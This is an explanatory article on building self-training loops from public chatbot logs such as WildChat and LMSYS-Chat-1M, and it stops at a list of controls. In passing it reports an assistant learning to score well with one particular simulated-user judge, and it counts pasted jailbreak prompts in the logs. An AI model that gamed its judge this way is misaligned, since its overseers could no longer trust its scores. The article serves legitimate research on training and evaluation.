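# Public chatbot logs as test material for self-training loops

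## What is a self-training loop, and why run one on public chat logs?

A self-training loop trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a set of prompts, an acceptance filter keeps some of the answers, and the developer trains the model on those. The retrained model then answers prompts, and the cycle repeats. Each pass is called a round. The starting model is generation 0, and the model produced by round n is generation n. The acceptance filter can be a rule, another model or a person. The choice of filter matters a great deal because, in a pure version of the loop, nothing else separates good answers from bad ones.

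Companies that run chatbots do something similar with their customers, in a process called the deployment loop. A company releases a model and stores the conversations people have with it. It trains a successor partly on some of these conversations, leaving out others, such as those of users who have opted out. Once the company releases the successor, people's conversations with it become candidates for the next round of training. ChatGPT improves through further training on the conversations of people who have not opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets consumer users of Claude choose whether their chats and coding sessions are used to train future models.

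*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of six large American developers as they stood in May 2025. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, but their policies often left out essential details of how they did so. Researchers outside these companies therefore have to build an imitation of the deployment loop to study what it does to a model over several rounds.

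### The laboratory version

The basic method comes from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A slow search program (the expert) looked ahead through thousands of simulated games before each move, and a fast neural network (the apprentice) learned to imitate its choices. The improved network then guided the search, which made the expert stronger for the next round. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to language models and replaced the expert with an answer key. The researchers had questions with correct answers but almost no worked reasoning. The model wrote out reasoning and an answer for every question, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that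 ended in the right answer. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising. The model learned nothing from questions it got wrong, so the loop eventually stalled. To fix this, the researchers gave the model the correct answers to those questions as hints, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on the results with the hints removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, their six-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large.

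One prompt is enough to show the mechanics. Suppose it reads: "Pens come in packs of three and a pack costs $2. What do twelve pens cost?" The model answers four times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so the answers differ:

- Twelve pens are four packs, and four times $2 is $8.
- Twelve pens at $2 each cost $24.
- Three times $2 is $6, and $2 more makes $8.
- Twelve divided by three is four, so they cost $4.

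The filter here is a line of code that compares the final number with the answer key, which holds 8. It keeps the pack-counting answer, but also the one that adds $2 for no reason, because that one happens to reach 8 too. This is a problem in practice. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried STaR's hints in preliminary experiments and got substantially more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

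The two accepted answers join the accepted answers to thousands of other prompts as training data. The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of an example answer. Training reduces the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the answer. If the model gave "packs" a probability of 0.20 after "Twelve pens are four", that token contributes about 1.61 to the total, and raising the probability to 0.25 reduces its contribution to about 1.39. After many such updates, the developer has generation 1, which should count packs more often on similar questions but may also add a stray $2 a little more often. The answers of $24 and $4 are not used in training.

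Two other methods, preference training and reinforcement learning, do use the failures. Preference training works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, such as the pack-counting answer and the $24 one. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Reinforcement learning gives each answer a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase its average reward. In its standard form, the model keeps producing fresh answers as it changes, whereas a self-training loop collects a whole batch from one generation before training starts. Singh and colleagues chose batches because constant resampling takes a lot of computation when the model is large.

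Singh and colleagues' own loop was very simple. A model from Google's PaLM 2 family wrote many solutions to each problem, the researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions that passed a yes-or-no check, and they repeated the process a few times. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they started each round of training from the original model rather than the latest generation. This gave similar scores on the practised tasks and much better scores on related tasks that the model had not practised. The resulting models beat models fine-tuned on human-written solutions, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which Singh and colleagues attributed to possible overfitting on a small set of problems.

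*RL-STaR* (2024) lists later methods that build on STaR, including V-STaR, which also trains a verifier on both right and wrong solutions, and Lean-STaR, which adds informal reasoning to the writing of formal proofs. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, and describes it as a method that often improves accuracy but worsens calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its actual success rate less well. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) observes that most of this work measures one or a few rounds of improvement on a fixed benchmark, and instead retrains small models nightly over simulated periods of up to a year. A deployment loop has no natural last round, so the short experiments cover only its beginning.

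### Exam questions and open conversation

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, code or puzzles because they are convenient. Singh and colleagues say they picked competition mathematics and introductory programming because a machine can mark the output right or wrong. Such prompts are sensible for studying a training method, but poor for finding out what happens to a model that trains on its users' chats.

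According to a Harvard summary of research on ChatGPT, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in June 2025, while practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The mix must be very different in products built for programmers. An exam question is self-contained and has one right answer, which the person asking already knows. A user's request often has none of these properties. It may leave out much of the context or depend on earlier messages, and the user may change its aim after seeing a first attempt.

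Unlike the pens problem, a request such as "make this email to my landlord about the heater sound firmer but not rude", followed by the email, has no answer key. The model again writes four answers. A program could check that each version mentions the heater and stays under 200 words, and all four might pass. Which answers are good depends on the landlord, how the user wants to come across, and ultimately whether anyone repairs the heater, which happens days later and outside the chat.

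An outcome label would settle the matter, because it records whether the answer achieved what the user needed, not what the user said about it. In the pens example, the answer key is close to an outcome label. For the email, the company is likely to have at most a follow-up message, which is the user's next message after the reply. This might be a "thanks", a request for something shorter or an unrelated question about dinner, and often there is none. Kongsilp notes that users often thank the assistant for trying, even when it failed, and move on. A filter that treated thanks as success would therefore let failed answers into the training data. These errors, called false acceptances, matter more in a loop than in a single round of training, because the next generation learns from them and then writes the next batch of answers.

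The exam-like experiments can be defended as models of deployment. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) set out to imitate the deployment loop, and still used planning puzzles with a program as the judge. It argues that people are more likely to publish or reuse an answer that works, so a correctness check can stand in for what users select. This seems about right for a puzzle, or for code that either runs or crashes. The argument gets weaker as users become less able to tell success from failure, and it may hardly hold at all for medical advice or a summary of a document that the user has not read. Results from an experiment with a perfect checker are therefore best read as an upper bound. Kongsilp uses a judge with access to the true outcome, which no deployed system has, for the same purpose.

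Developers have long paid annotators to rank answers, which extends training to prompts that no program can check. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, object that annotators judge isolated queries in an artificial setting, so their labels reflect their own opinions more than users' goals. For example, an annotator can say which version of the landlord email reads best, but has no stake in the outcome because they don't live in the flat.

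### Logged prompts and simulated users

Public chat logs can provide better prompts. WildChat holds more than a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection that covers many models. A researcher can take the users' messages from these logs and give them to the model under study in place of exam questions. These messages have typos, missing context and changes of subject that exam writers are unlikely to include.

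The logged replies are harder to use. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in WildChat. This makes them off-policy data for any other model, meaning that they don't come from the model being trained. They also lack labels, expert demonstrations and rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues still trained on them, using an objective they describe as a biased approximation of the one they would have used on the model's own replies. A self-training loop needs the model's own replies by definition, so the experimenter sets the logged reply aside and has the model write a new one, called a regenerated reply. Jin and colleagues did this when they kept only the user messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write the replies.

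When the model regenerates an answer, the logged user's reaction to the old one may no longer apply. For example, the user may have complained that an email was too long, but the new email may be short. The original user isn't available to judge the new answer, so another judge is needed. The obvious candidate is a simulated user, a language model that writes the user's messages, judges the answers, or does both. It replaces the checking program of the exam-style loop, just as the logged prompts replace the exam questions. In principle, it can react to any answer to any prompt, in every round, at low cost.

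A simulated user may not react as a person would. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a deployment loop at the coding company Cursor that turns real users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. They had previously relied mainly on simulated coding environments, and they report that the user was the hardest part to model, much harder than the computer. Cursor can avoid this problem by learning from its customers. Most academic researchers can't, so a log plus a simulated user may be the closest thing to a deployment loop available to them.

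Using public chat logs in this way has three limitations. The logs record what people typed but rarely what happened to the email, essay or code afterwards, and a simulated user has no access to that information either. The people in the logs talked to the original chatbots, not to generation 1 or any later model, so their messages cannot show how their requests or complaints would have changed as the model changed. They also came for help with their own tasks, so it is doubtful how far any permission they gave extends to training new models on their words.

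## What do WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain?

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each hold about a million conversations from a free public website, collected between April 2023 and spring 2024. The two sites offered different models and attracted somewhat different people. A self-training loop built on these logs trains a model on whatever those people asked, so it matters who they were and how much of the traffic was automated.

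### WildChat

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, collected WildChat by running two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI software. One chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and the other used GPT-4. Visitors could use both for free and without an account if they agreed to have their chats collected. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that WildChat contains 1,039,785 conversations from between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, of which 478,498 are in English.

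The conversations came from about 205,000 IP addresses. They average 2.5 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it, and 41% have more than one turn. The rest contain no follow-up message from the user. The replies come from six snapshots (dated versions) of the two models.

WildChat's metadata is unusually detailed. *WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a search tool that can filter the logs by language, country, state, model and hashed IP address, a code that stands for the address without showing it. Selecting one hashed address brings up every conversation from it, so a researcher running a training experiment can put all of one person's conversations in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model might do well on test prompts only because they are slight variations on ones it was trained on. The method is imperfect because people change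 networks and several people can share an address.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes one million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. The conversations come from the group's website, which began as a demo of its open model Vicuna and grew into Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. Visitors could talk to one model, choose two models to answer side by side, or enter a "battle" between two anonymous models.

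Vicuna-13B was the default model and accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4 and 2,241 for Claude 2. Most of the logged replies come from small open models of 2023, which are very weak by current standards. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for. The first copy scored 47.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 6.03 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The second scored 45.0 and 5.86. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the open models' answers were the weak part, and suggested that others keep the prompts and regenerate the answers. The set of upvoted answers also contained little more than half as much text, which may explain some of the gap.

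The dataset doesn't include the votes used in that experiment because Zheng and colleagues withheld them until they could check their quality. Researchers who want human preferences must therefore use other releases from the same website. They also can't tell which conversations were battles, as Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) point out in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*

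| Field | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and logged replies | Yes | Yes |
| Model that wrote the reply | Yes, by snapshot | Yes |
| Language | Yes | Yes |
| Flag for toxic or unsafe content | Yes | Yes |
| Flag for redacted personal details | Yes | Yes |
| Time of the conversation | Yes | No |
| Hashed IP address | Yes | No |
| Country and state | Yes | No |
| Battle, side-by-side or single chat | Single chat only | Not recorded |
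| Votes or ratings from users | Never collected | Collected in part, not released |
| Outcome label | No | No |

Redacted names in the logs can carry over into a model's training data. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) reports placeholders such as NAME_1 in 28.2% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, but redaction marks in only 0.8% of WildChat's. A model asked to write a reference for NAME_1 will probably write about NAME_1. If the filter accepts the letter, the next generation of the model learns to treat such placeholders as real names. Replacing them with invented names before the first round should prevent this.

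### Who wrote the prompts?

The users of both websites were unrepresentative of the public. The Allen Institute for AI says visitors to its site were mostly developers and others connected with the IT sector, because those are the people who browse Hugging Face. It adds that the lack of registration may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid if they could be identified. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topic clusters, of which five concerned software and three concerned unsafe subjects.

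OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, or a little over 5%, most of them for sexual content. The true share is probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed. WildChat's share seems to be larger, although the two datasets may use different criteria for toxicity. In a later, larger edition, WildChat-4.8M, the toxicity filter caught 1.54 million conversations, about a third of the total, and left 3.20 million, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

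Many people came to LMSYS's website to test the models, which affects what the prompts contain. Zeng and colleagues examined 777,453 English conversations and found that the moderation tool flagged 4.03% of first messages and 3.25% of later ones. They also searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and found 6,403 matching messages but only 2,199 different texts, so people were mostly pasting in prompts that were already circulating.

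The mix of prompts also depends on the model. Users' harassment rates differed thirteenfold between models, and Zeng and colleagues trace most of this difference to users' first messages, sent before the model had written anything. In figures from Zheng and colleagues, about 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B contain a flagged user message, against 3% for Vicuna-13B. Sampling equally from all 25 models will therefore give a different set of prompts from sampling the whole pool.

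These prompts affect the choice of filter. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak wants the model to comply, so a simulated user that plays that person faithfully may reward compliance and reject a refusal. An experimenter can keep the flagged prompts and add a separate safety check, or remove them, which makes the loop safer but less like the traffic on these sites.

The logs differ in more than topic and toxicity. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to guess which dataset a conversation came from, using only the users' messages, with telltale marks such as NAME_1 deleted. It separated WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M with 78.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When they selected subsets that matched on task, topic, type of follow-up and length, accuracy fell only to 74.9%, so something in the way people wrote still indicated the source. The result of a loop run on one dataset could therefore depend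 partly on that dataset, and it makes sense to check it by running the same loop on the other. Even if both runs agree, the result may not hold for other users, because both sets of prompts come from people who sought out a free chatbot demo in 2023 or 2024.

### The larger WildChat and its robots

WildChat-4.8M extends the collection to July 2025 and adds newer OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o1. The public version holds only 3.2 million conversations because it leaves out those flagged as toxic. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the dataset records, to the second, when OpenAI's server created each reply and when WildChat's server had received all of it.

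Much of the new material isn't ordinary conversation. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports 5.2 million turns in the 3.2 million conversations, or about 1.6 turns each, down from 2.5 in the original WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), of Cornell University and Microsoft Research, found the likely reason. From September 2024, the number of conversations per day shows enormous spikes, driven by programs that repeatedly sent the same instructions with a different piece of text attached. The people running them were apparently using the free chatbot as a free computing service.

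Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. By this definition, WildChat-4.8M has 774 templates, which make up 39% of the dataset. The most common, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a character named Zexy who chats with players of the game Blockman Go. The second, with 145,547 copies, is a request to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Other templates are requests to sort job advertisements, label financial terms or tidy up lists of ingredients. A random sample of 10,000 conversations should contain about 3,900 templated ones, including 630 from the Zexy template and 455 from the Midjourney one, so a model trained on its answers to the sample would get a lot of practice at playing Zexy.

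Researchers have cleaned the data in two quite different ways. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onward. They had tried removing only the templated conversations, which cut the spikes by more than half but still left implausible numbers of users. The user-simulator study took the other route and filtered by content:

- It started with 3,199,860 conversations and removed duplicates, which left 2,869,082.
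- It removed conversations that were already in the original WildChat, which left 2,110,103.
- It kept only those in English, which left 1,016,665.
- It removed conversations with frequently repeated sequences of seven words, which left 247,830.

Less than 8% of the public release remained. Both methods have drawbacks. The date cutoff discards the newest part of the log, including every conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o together account for 90% of the conversations, so the cutoff removes much of what made the new edition attractive. It also leaves Midjourney requests in the data, because they arrived throughout the period. Deng and colleagues had already noticed a Midjourney cluster in the original WildChat. Filtering by repeated phrases keeps the recent conversations but may delete ordinary requests that share stock wording.

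Automated requests are real demand, which is a reason to keep some templates in an experiment about a programming interface. For a loop that imitates a consumer chatbot, it seems best to remove repeated prompts first and then compare the results with and without data from after August 2024.

### New replies to the old prompts

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) used 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to generate new replies to the prompts from the original WildChat. Generating them took about two months and 10,000 hours of computation on H100 chips. Most of the files in NYU DICE Lab's *wildchat 50m* contain close to 990,000 conversations, but some contain only 250,000 or 300,000. Feuer and Hegde added no new prompts, so the users' later messages still respond to the original replies.

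The collection helps a self-training loop mainly at the start. If generation 0 is one of the 54 models, its file can supply the regenerated replies for the first round. The next round needs replies from generation 1, which the collection does not contain.

The collection also makes it possible to test how much the replies matter when the prompts stay the same. Feuer and Hegde fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 250,000 conversations, each time with replies from a different model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the score was 41.0 with replies from Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4 with replies from Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, the scores for all six sources of replies fell between 0.28 and 0.31. The source of the replies thus had a large effect on the judge's scores but hardly any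 on this test of knowledge. A self-training loop that uses a model as its acceptance filter could show the same pattern, with the filter accepting more answers even though the trained model's knowledge has not improved.

Feuer and Hegde also tried mixing replies from several models. The mixture performed about as well as the average of its parts, so they recommend finding the best single source instead.

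### How do the logs compare with ordinary use?

The best direct comparison is Hicke and Tomlinson's, because they had access to the private logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot as well as WildChat-4.8M. They took Copilot conversations from April to September 2024, classified both sets with the same prompts to GPT-4o-mini, and grouped users by how many days they had been active. These are the shares of some subjects among the least active users, who had used the chatbot on one to ten days:

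| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M, before September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Creative writing is six times as common in WildChat as in Copilot, and travel is about a fifth as common. At the start of the period, 62.4% of Copilot conversations were simple factual lookups, compared with 32.2% of WildChat's. By the end, 55.3% of WildChat conversations were requests to write or edit text, compared with 11.6% of Copilot's. WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For subjects, the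 divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for Copilot's least active users and 0.19 for its most active.

Bing Copilot is hardly a neutral standard, however, because it sits beside a search engine and some users typed in the name of a website just to get there. The comparison also covers only English-language use of Copilot. But programming has a 4.2% share in the Harvard summary of ChatGPT use, while *Developer-LLM Conversations* found code in 18.4% of WildChat-4.8M's conversations, which suggests that WildChat leans too far towards programming as well. A conversation can contain code without being mainly about programming, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

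A researcher can correct part of this by reweighting, which means drawing fewer stories and more travel questions until the mix of subjects matches a provider's published shares. Suh and Chang's classifier could still tell the datasets apart after matching, which suggests a limit to how much reweighting can achieve. Reweighting also can't add kinds of request that the logs lack.

### Agents and long tasks

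The most important of these gaps is work by agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine or a command line and may take many steps before they report back. In WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a person and a model exchange text, and neither opens a file or runs a program. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours, and an experimenter can't use these older logs to imitate a deployment loop for such a product.

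Public logs of agents began to appear in 2026, and nearly all of them are about software. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and made the records public. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls, or about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session, compared with WildChat's 2.5 turns. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The log also records which lines of code the agent wrote and which ones the developer kept, which is much more concrete evidence of usefulness than anything in the chat logs.

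*AgentLogs* (2026) is far larger, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It includes the prompts, the agent's reasoning text and every tool call with its result. Nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) is more varied over time, with 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. It combines an early portion of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers exported using another tool, SpecStory, and left in public projects.

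These logs have selection problems of their own. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who work in public, and *AgentLogs* argues that the sample is skewed towards successful sessions because developers have to commit the records along with their code. Baumann and colleagues tested how much missing failures could lower the average success score, which a language model had put at 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions had failed and never reached the log, the true average would be 58.6.

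ShareChat contains ordinary chats with more recent models, which users chose to publish between April 2023 and October 2025. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in one version, with 94,086 from ChatGPT, 14,612 from the search service Perplexity, 13,149 from Grok, 6,826 from Gemini and 911 from Claude. ShareChat covers companies that WildChat leaves out, but people seldom publish dull or embarrassing exchanges. Suh and Chang also use 140,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2025, which include the users' votes.

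Agent logs are also harder to reuse than chat logs. A model can regenerate a reply to a WildChat prompt from the text of the conversation alone. For a coding agent's work, the experimenter has to restore the project's files as they were when the agent started, install the same software and let the new model run its own commands. The logged results no longer apply once the new model runs a different command from the original agent.

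## How is a loop built from logged prompts?

Building a loop on WildChat takes some preparation, then a short routine repeated every round. The difficult part is deciding what to do with each logged conversation after the first user message, because later user messages respond to replies that the new model didn't write.

### Preparing the prompts

The experimenter first removes duplicates, but researchers don't agree on how. Three studies that cleaned WildChat's English conversations kept very different numbers of them. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates and kept 384,336 conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* dropped conversations whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the log, and kept 301,396. *Training User Simulators with Latent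 Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) started from a non-toxic subset of 529,428 conversations, kept the English ones and dropped those whose opening messages had repeated ten-word sequences, which left 135,901. Two loops "on WildChat" could therefore train on different prompts, so anyone who publishes one should state the deduplication rule.

The next step is to set aside test prompts. The split should be by user, so that no one's conversations appear in both the training and test sets. *Flipping the Dialogue* assigned 90% of each country's users to training, 5% to validation and 5% to testing, which keeps the mix of countries similar in all three sets.

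A loop that imitates deployment should also split by date, because a deployed model learns from past requests and then meets later ones. For example, with a cutoff of 1 January 2024, the experimenter would take only earlier conversations from the training users and only later ones from the test users. This discards some data, but WildChat has plenty. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no hashed addresses or timestamps, so an experimenter can only group similar prompts and keep each group on one side of the split.

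Two leaks are easy to overlook. WildBench, a popular test of chat models, consists of difficult requests from WildChat, so Naous, Boutilier and colleagues removed its source conversations from their data before training. The simulated user can also cause a leak if it was trained on the same conversations that supply the loop's prompts. It may repeat a complaint it memorised from the real user, even when the new answer gives no cause for it. Training the simulator on one group of users and taking the prompts from another avoids this.

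### One round, step by step

The whole procedure fits in a few lines. The numbers are only examples.

```
prompts = remove_duplicates(clean(log))
train, test = split_by_user_and_date(prompts)
model = generation_0

for each round:
    batch = 10,000 prompts from train that no earlier round used
    accepted = empty list
    for each prompt in batch:
        answers = 4 different answers from model
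        ratings = simulated user's rating of each answer, 1 to 5
        best = the answer with the highest rating
        if best has a rating of 4 or 5:
            add (prompt, best) to accepted
    examples = 5,000 random items from accepted
    model = fine_tune(generation_0, examples)
    score model on test, using a different judge
```

The training split in the user-simulator study has 268,636 conversations, enough for 26 rounds of 10,000 prompts. Using new prompts in each round should reduce the kind of overfitting that Singh and colleagues suspected in their loop. The experimenter can draw prompts at random or in date order. Date order is closer to deployment, but a change between rounds might then come from a change in what people were asking, so random order is better for a first experiment.

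Keeping only the best of the four answers to each prompt limits how far the training data shifts towards things the model already does well. If the filter kept every highly rated answer, easy prompts would supply four examples each and hard prompts one or none. Some shift remains because prompts without an acceptable answer still drop out. For one of their preference-training methods, Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

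The pseudocode restarts from generation 0 in every round, as Singh and colleagues did. The experimenter can also continue from the latest generation, but then the effects of bad examples from earlier rounds stay in the model's weights.

The test uses a different judge because a model can learn to score well with one particular simulator. In the user-simulator study, an assistant trained with a language model instructed to play a user. Its average score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With another simulator, trained on real users' messages, its score rose only from 60.9 to 72.9. Testing only with the first simulator would have considerably overestimated the improvement.

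### The follow-up message fits only the old reply

In the landlord email example, suppose the original chatbot wrote a 250-word letter that threatened to call a lawyer. The user replied, "Too long, and leave out the lawyer", and after a second attempt asked for a Spanish version. The model under study gets the same opening request and writes a firm, polite 80-word letter that doesn't mention a lawyer. The user's complaint doesn't apply to this letter, so an acceptance filter that uses the complaint will reject a good response.

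Some later messages still make sense after the change, such as the request for a Spanish version, which works with almost any letter. But the problem gets worse as conversations get longer. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were further attempts at the same task with feedback on the previous answer.

One solution is to keep the conversation unchanged and train on the logged replies as off-policy data. The complaint then still refers to the letter that caused it, and training can use this real person's reaction to make that letter less likely. However, the new model might never have threatened the landlord with a lawyer, in which case it learns to avoid a mistake it wouldn't have made. It also learns nothing about the faults in its own 80-word version.

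Treating the logged replies as good examples is riskier. As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on the replies in a subset of WildChat. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and it also got worse at following instructions and answering academic questions. The model was already better than some of the chatbots it was imitating.

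Another solution is to regenerate the replies and keep all the old user messages. Jin and colleagues did this to make WildLlamaChat, mainly because they wanted to train a Llama model without using GPT's output. They built it in several steps:

- They kept only English conversations and removed the Midjourney requests.
- They kept users with between 3 and 100 conversations, because fewer reveal little about a person's preferences and more usually indicate a program.
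- They removed conversations of more than ten turns.
- They used a language model to find users who gave meaningful feedback.
- They deleted the logged replies and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new ones from the surrounding context.

They then asked the model to revise its new replies in line with the old follow-up messages, and trained it to prefer the revised versions. In the landlord example, this would mean shortening an 80-word letter because someone had once complained about a 250-word one. The result might be too curt but would still count as the better answer in training. Jin and colleagues partly guarded against this by discarding any revision that a reward model scored below the original, but this filtering makes it harder to tell whether the model learned from the users' judgement or the reward model's.

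The mismatch may be milder than the example suggests. Feuer and Hegde regenerated WildChat's replies with 54 models and found the replies unusually similar to one another. If two models both write long letters, a complaint about length applies to both. Similar wording helps less when the complaint is about a specific error, such as a wrong date or a line of code that crashes.

The remaining option is to keep only the opening message and simulate everything after it. The simulated user reads the 80-word letter and might reply, "Good, but say that it's been broken for two weeks." This reply fits the new letter, and the simulator can respond to any later generation in the same way. But the simulator made up both the user's satisfaction and the two weeks, and nobody knows how long the heater was actually broken.

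This approach also discards a lot of real material. Jin and colleagues found that only 27% of the user messages in WildChat are opening requests, and another 40% are new requests later in a conversation. An experimenter can recover many of these later requests by using the ones that make sense on their own as opening prompts.

For a self-training loop, simulating the rest of the conversation seems the best of the three options. Off-policy training doesn't produce a loop, since the model's own answers never enter the data, and old follow-up messages become less relevant with every generation. The weakness of simulation is that the results depend heavily on the simulator, including how well it handles answers unlike those it learned from.

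*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* suggests a compromise for this last problem. The experimenter starts from any point in a real conversation and simulates only the next turn or two. In the landlord example, the model would be given the original letter and the real complaint, and would write its own second attempt. The simulated user would then judge that attempt. This keeps the simulator close to familiar situations, but with only one or two simulated turns, the model may not learn habits that help later, such as asking a question before it starts writing.

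### Why can't the logged replies be corrected?

Statisticians have a standard method for learning about one process from data that another process produced, called importance weighting. It gives more weight to the answers that the new model would write more often than the old one did, and less weight to the others:

weight = (new model's probability of the answer) ÷ (old model's probability of the answer)

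Suppose the old chatbot mentioned a lawyer in 80% of its letters and the new model does so in 10%. Users liked 25% of the letters with a lawyer and 75% of those without. Average approval in the log is 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 75% = 35%. The new model's letters would get 0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 75% = 70%, so the log average is half the true figure for the new model. The weights are 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125 for a letter with a lawyer and 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5 for one without. Applying them to the logged letters gives 0.80 × 0.125 × 25% + 0.20 × 4.5 × 75% = 70%, which matches the new model's approval. The same weights would correct the updates in training.

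In this example, the experimenter can estimate the old chatbot's probabilities by counting letters. Counting doesn't work for real replies, because nearly all of them are different. Instead, the experimenter needs the probability the old chatbot gave to each token of a reply, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole reply. WildChat stores only the text, and the experimenter can't tell from a single letter whether the chatbot would have written it nine times out of ten or once in a billion.

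This is why Kleine Buening and colleagues had to use a biased objective. They also tried to approximate the missing model by fine-tuning another model on its logged replies, but this made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments.

LMSYS-Chat-1M may be a partial exception because nearly half of its replies come from Vicuna-13B, whose weights are public. A researcher could run the model again and compute the probabilities of those replies, but would need the exact version, prompt format and randomness settings. Placeholders such as NAME_1 would also distort the result because Vicuna didn't write them.

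Even complete probabilities would be awkward to use, because small differences between the models multiply across tokens. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability just 5% lower than the old model did, the reply's weight is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 0.000035. A few replies with large weights can then dominate the training. A regenerated reply needs no correction if the experimenter uses it immediately, because it comes from the model being trained.

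### Controls

A score that rises over several rounds doesn't show that the filter worked. The score may rise because the model trains on more conversations, or because the training examples have a format that the judge scores highly.

Jin and colleagues used a judging model to compare their model's answers with ChatGPT's original replies. Their model won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on revisions that used feedback from users' follow-up messages. A version trained on answers rewritten from scratch, without that feedback, won 46.3% of the time. So about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback, which could easily have been credited with all of it if they hadn't trained the second version.

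Five controls would separate the filter's contribution from everything else:

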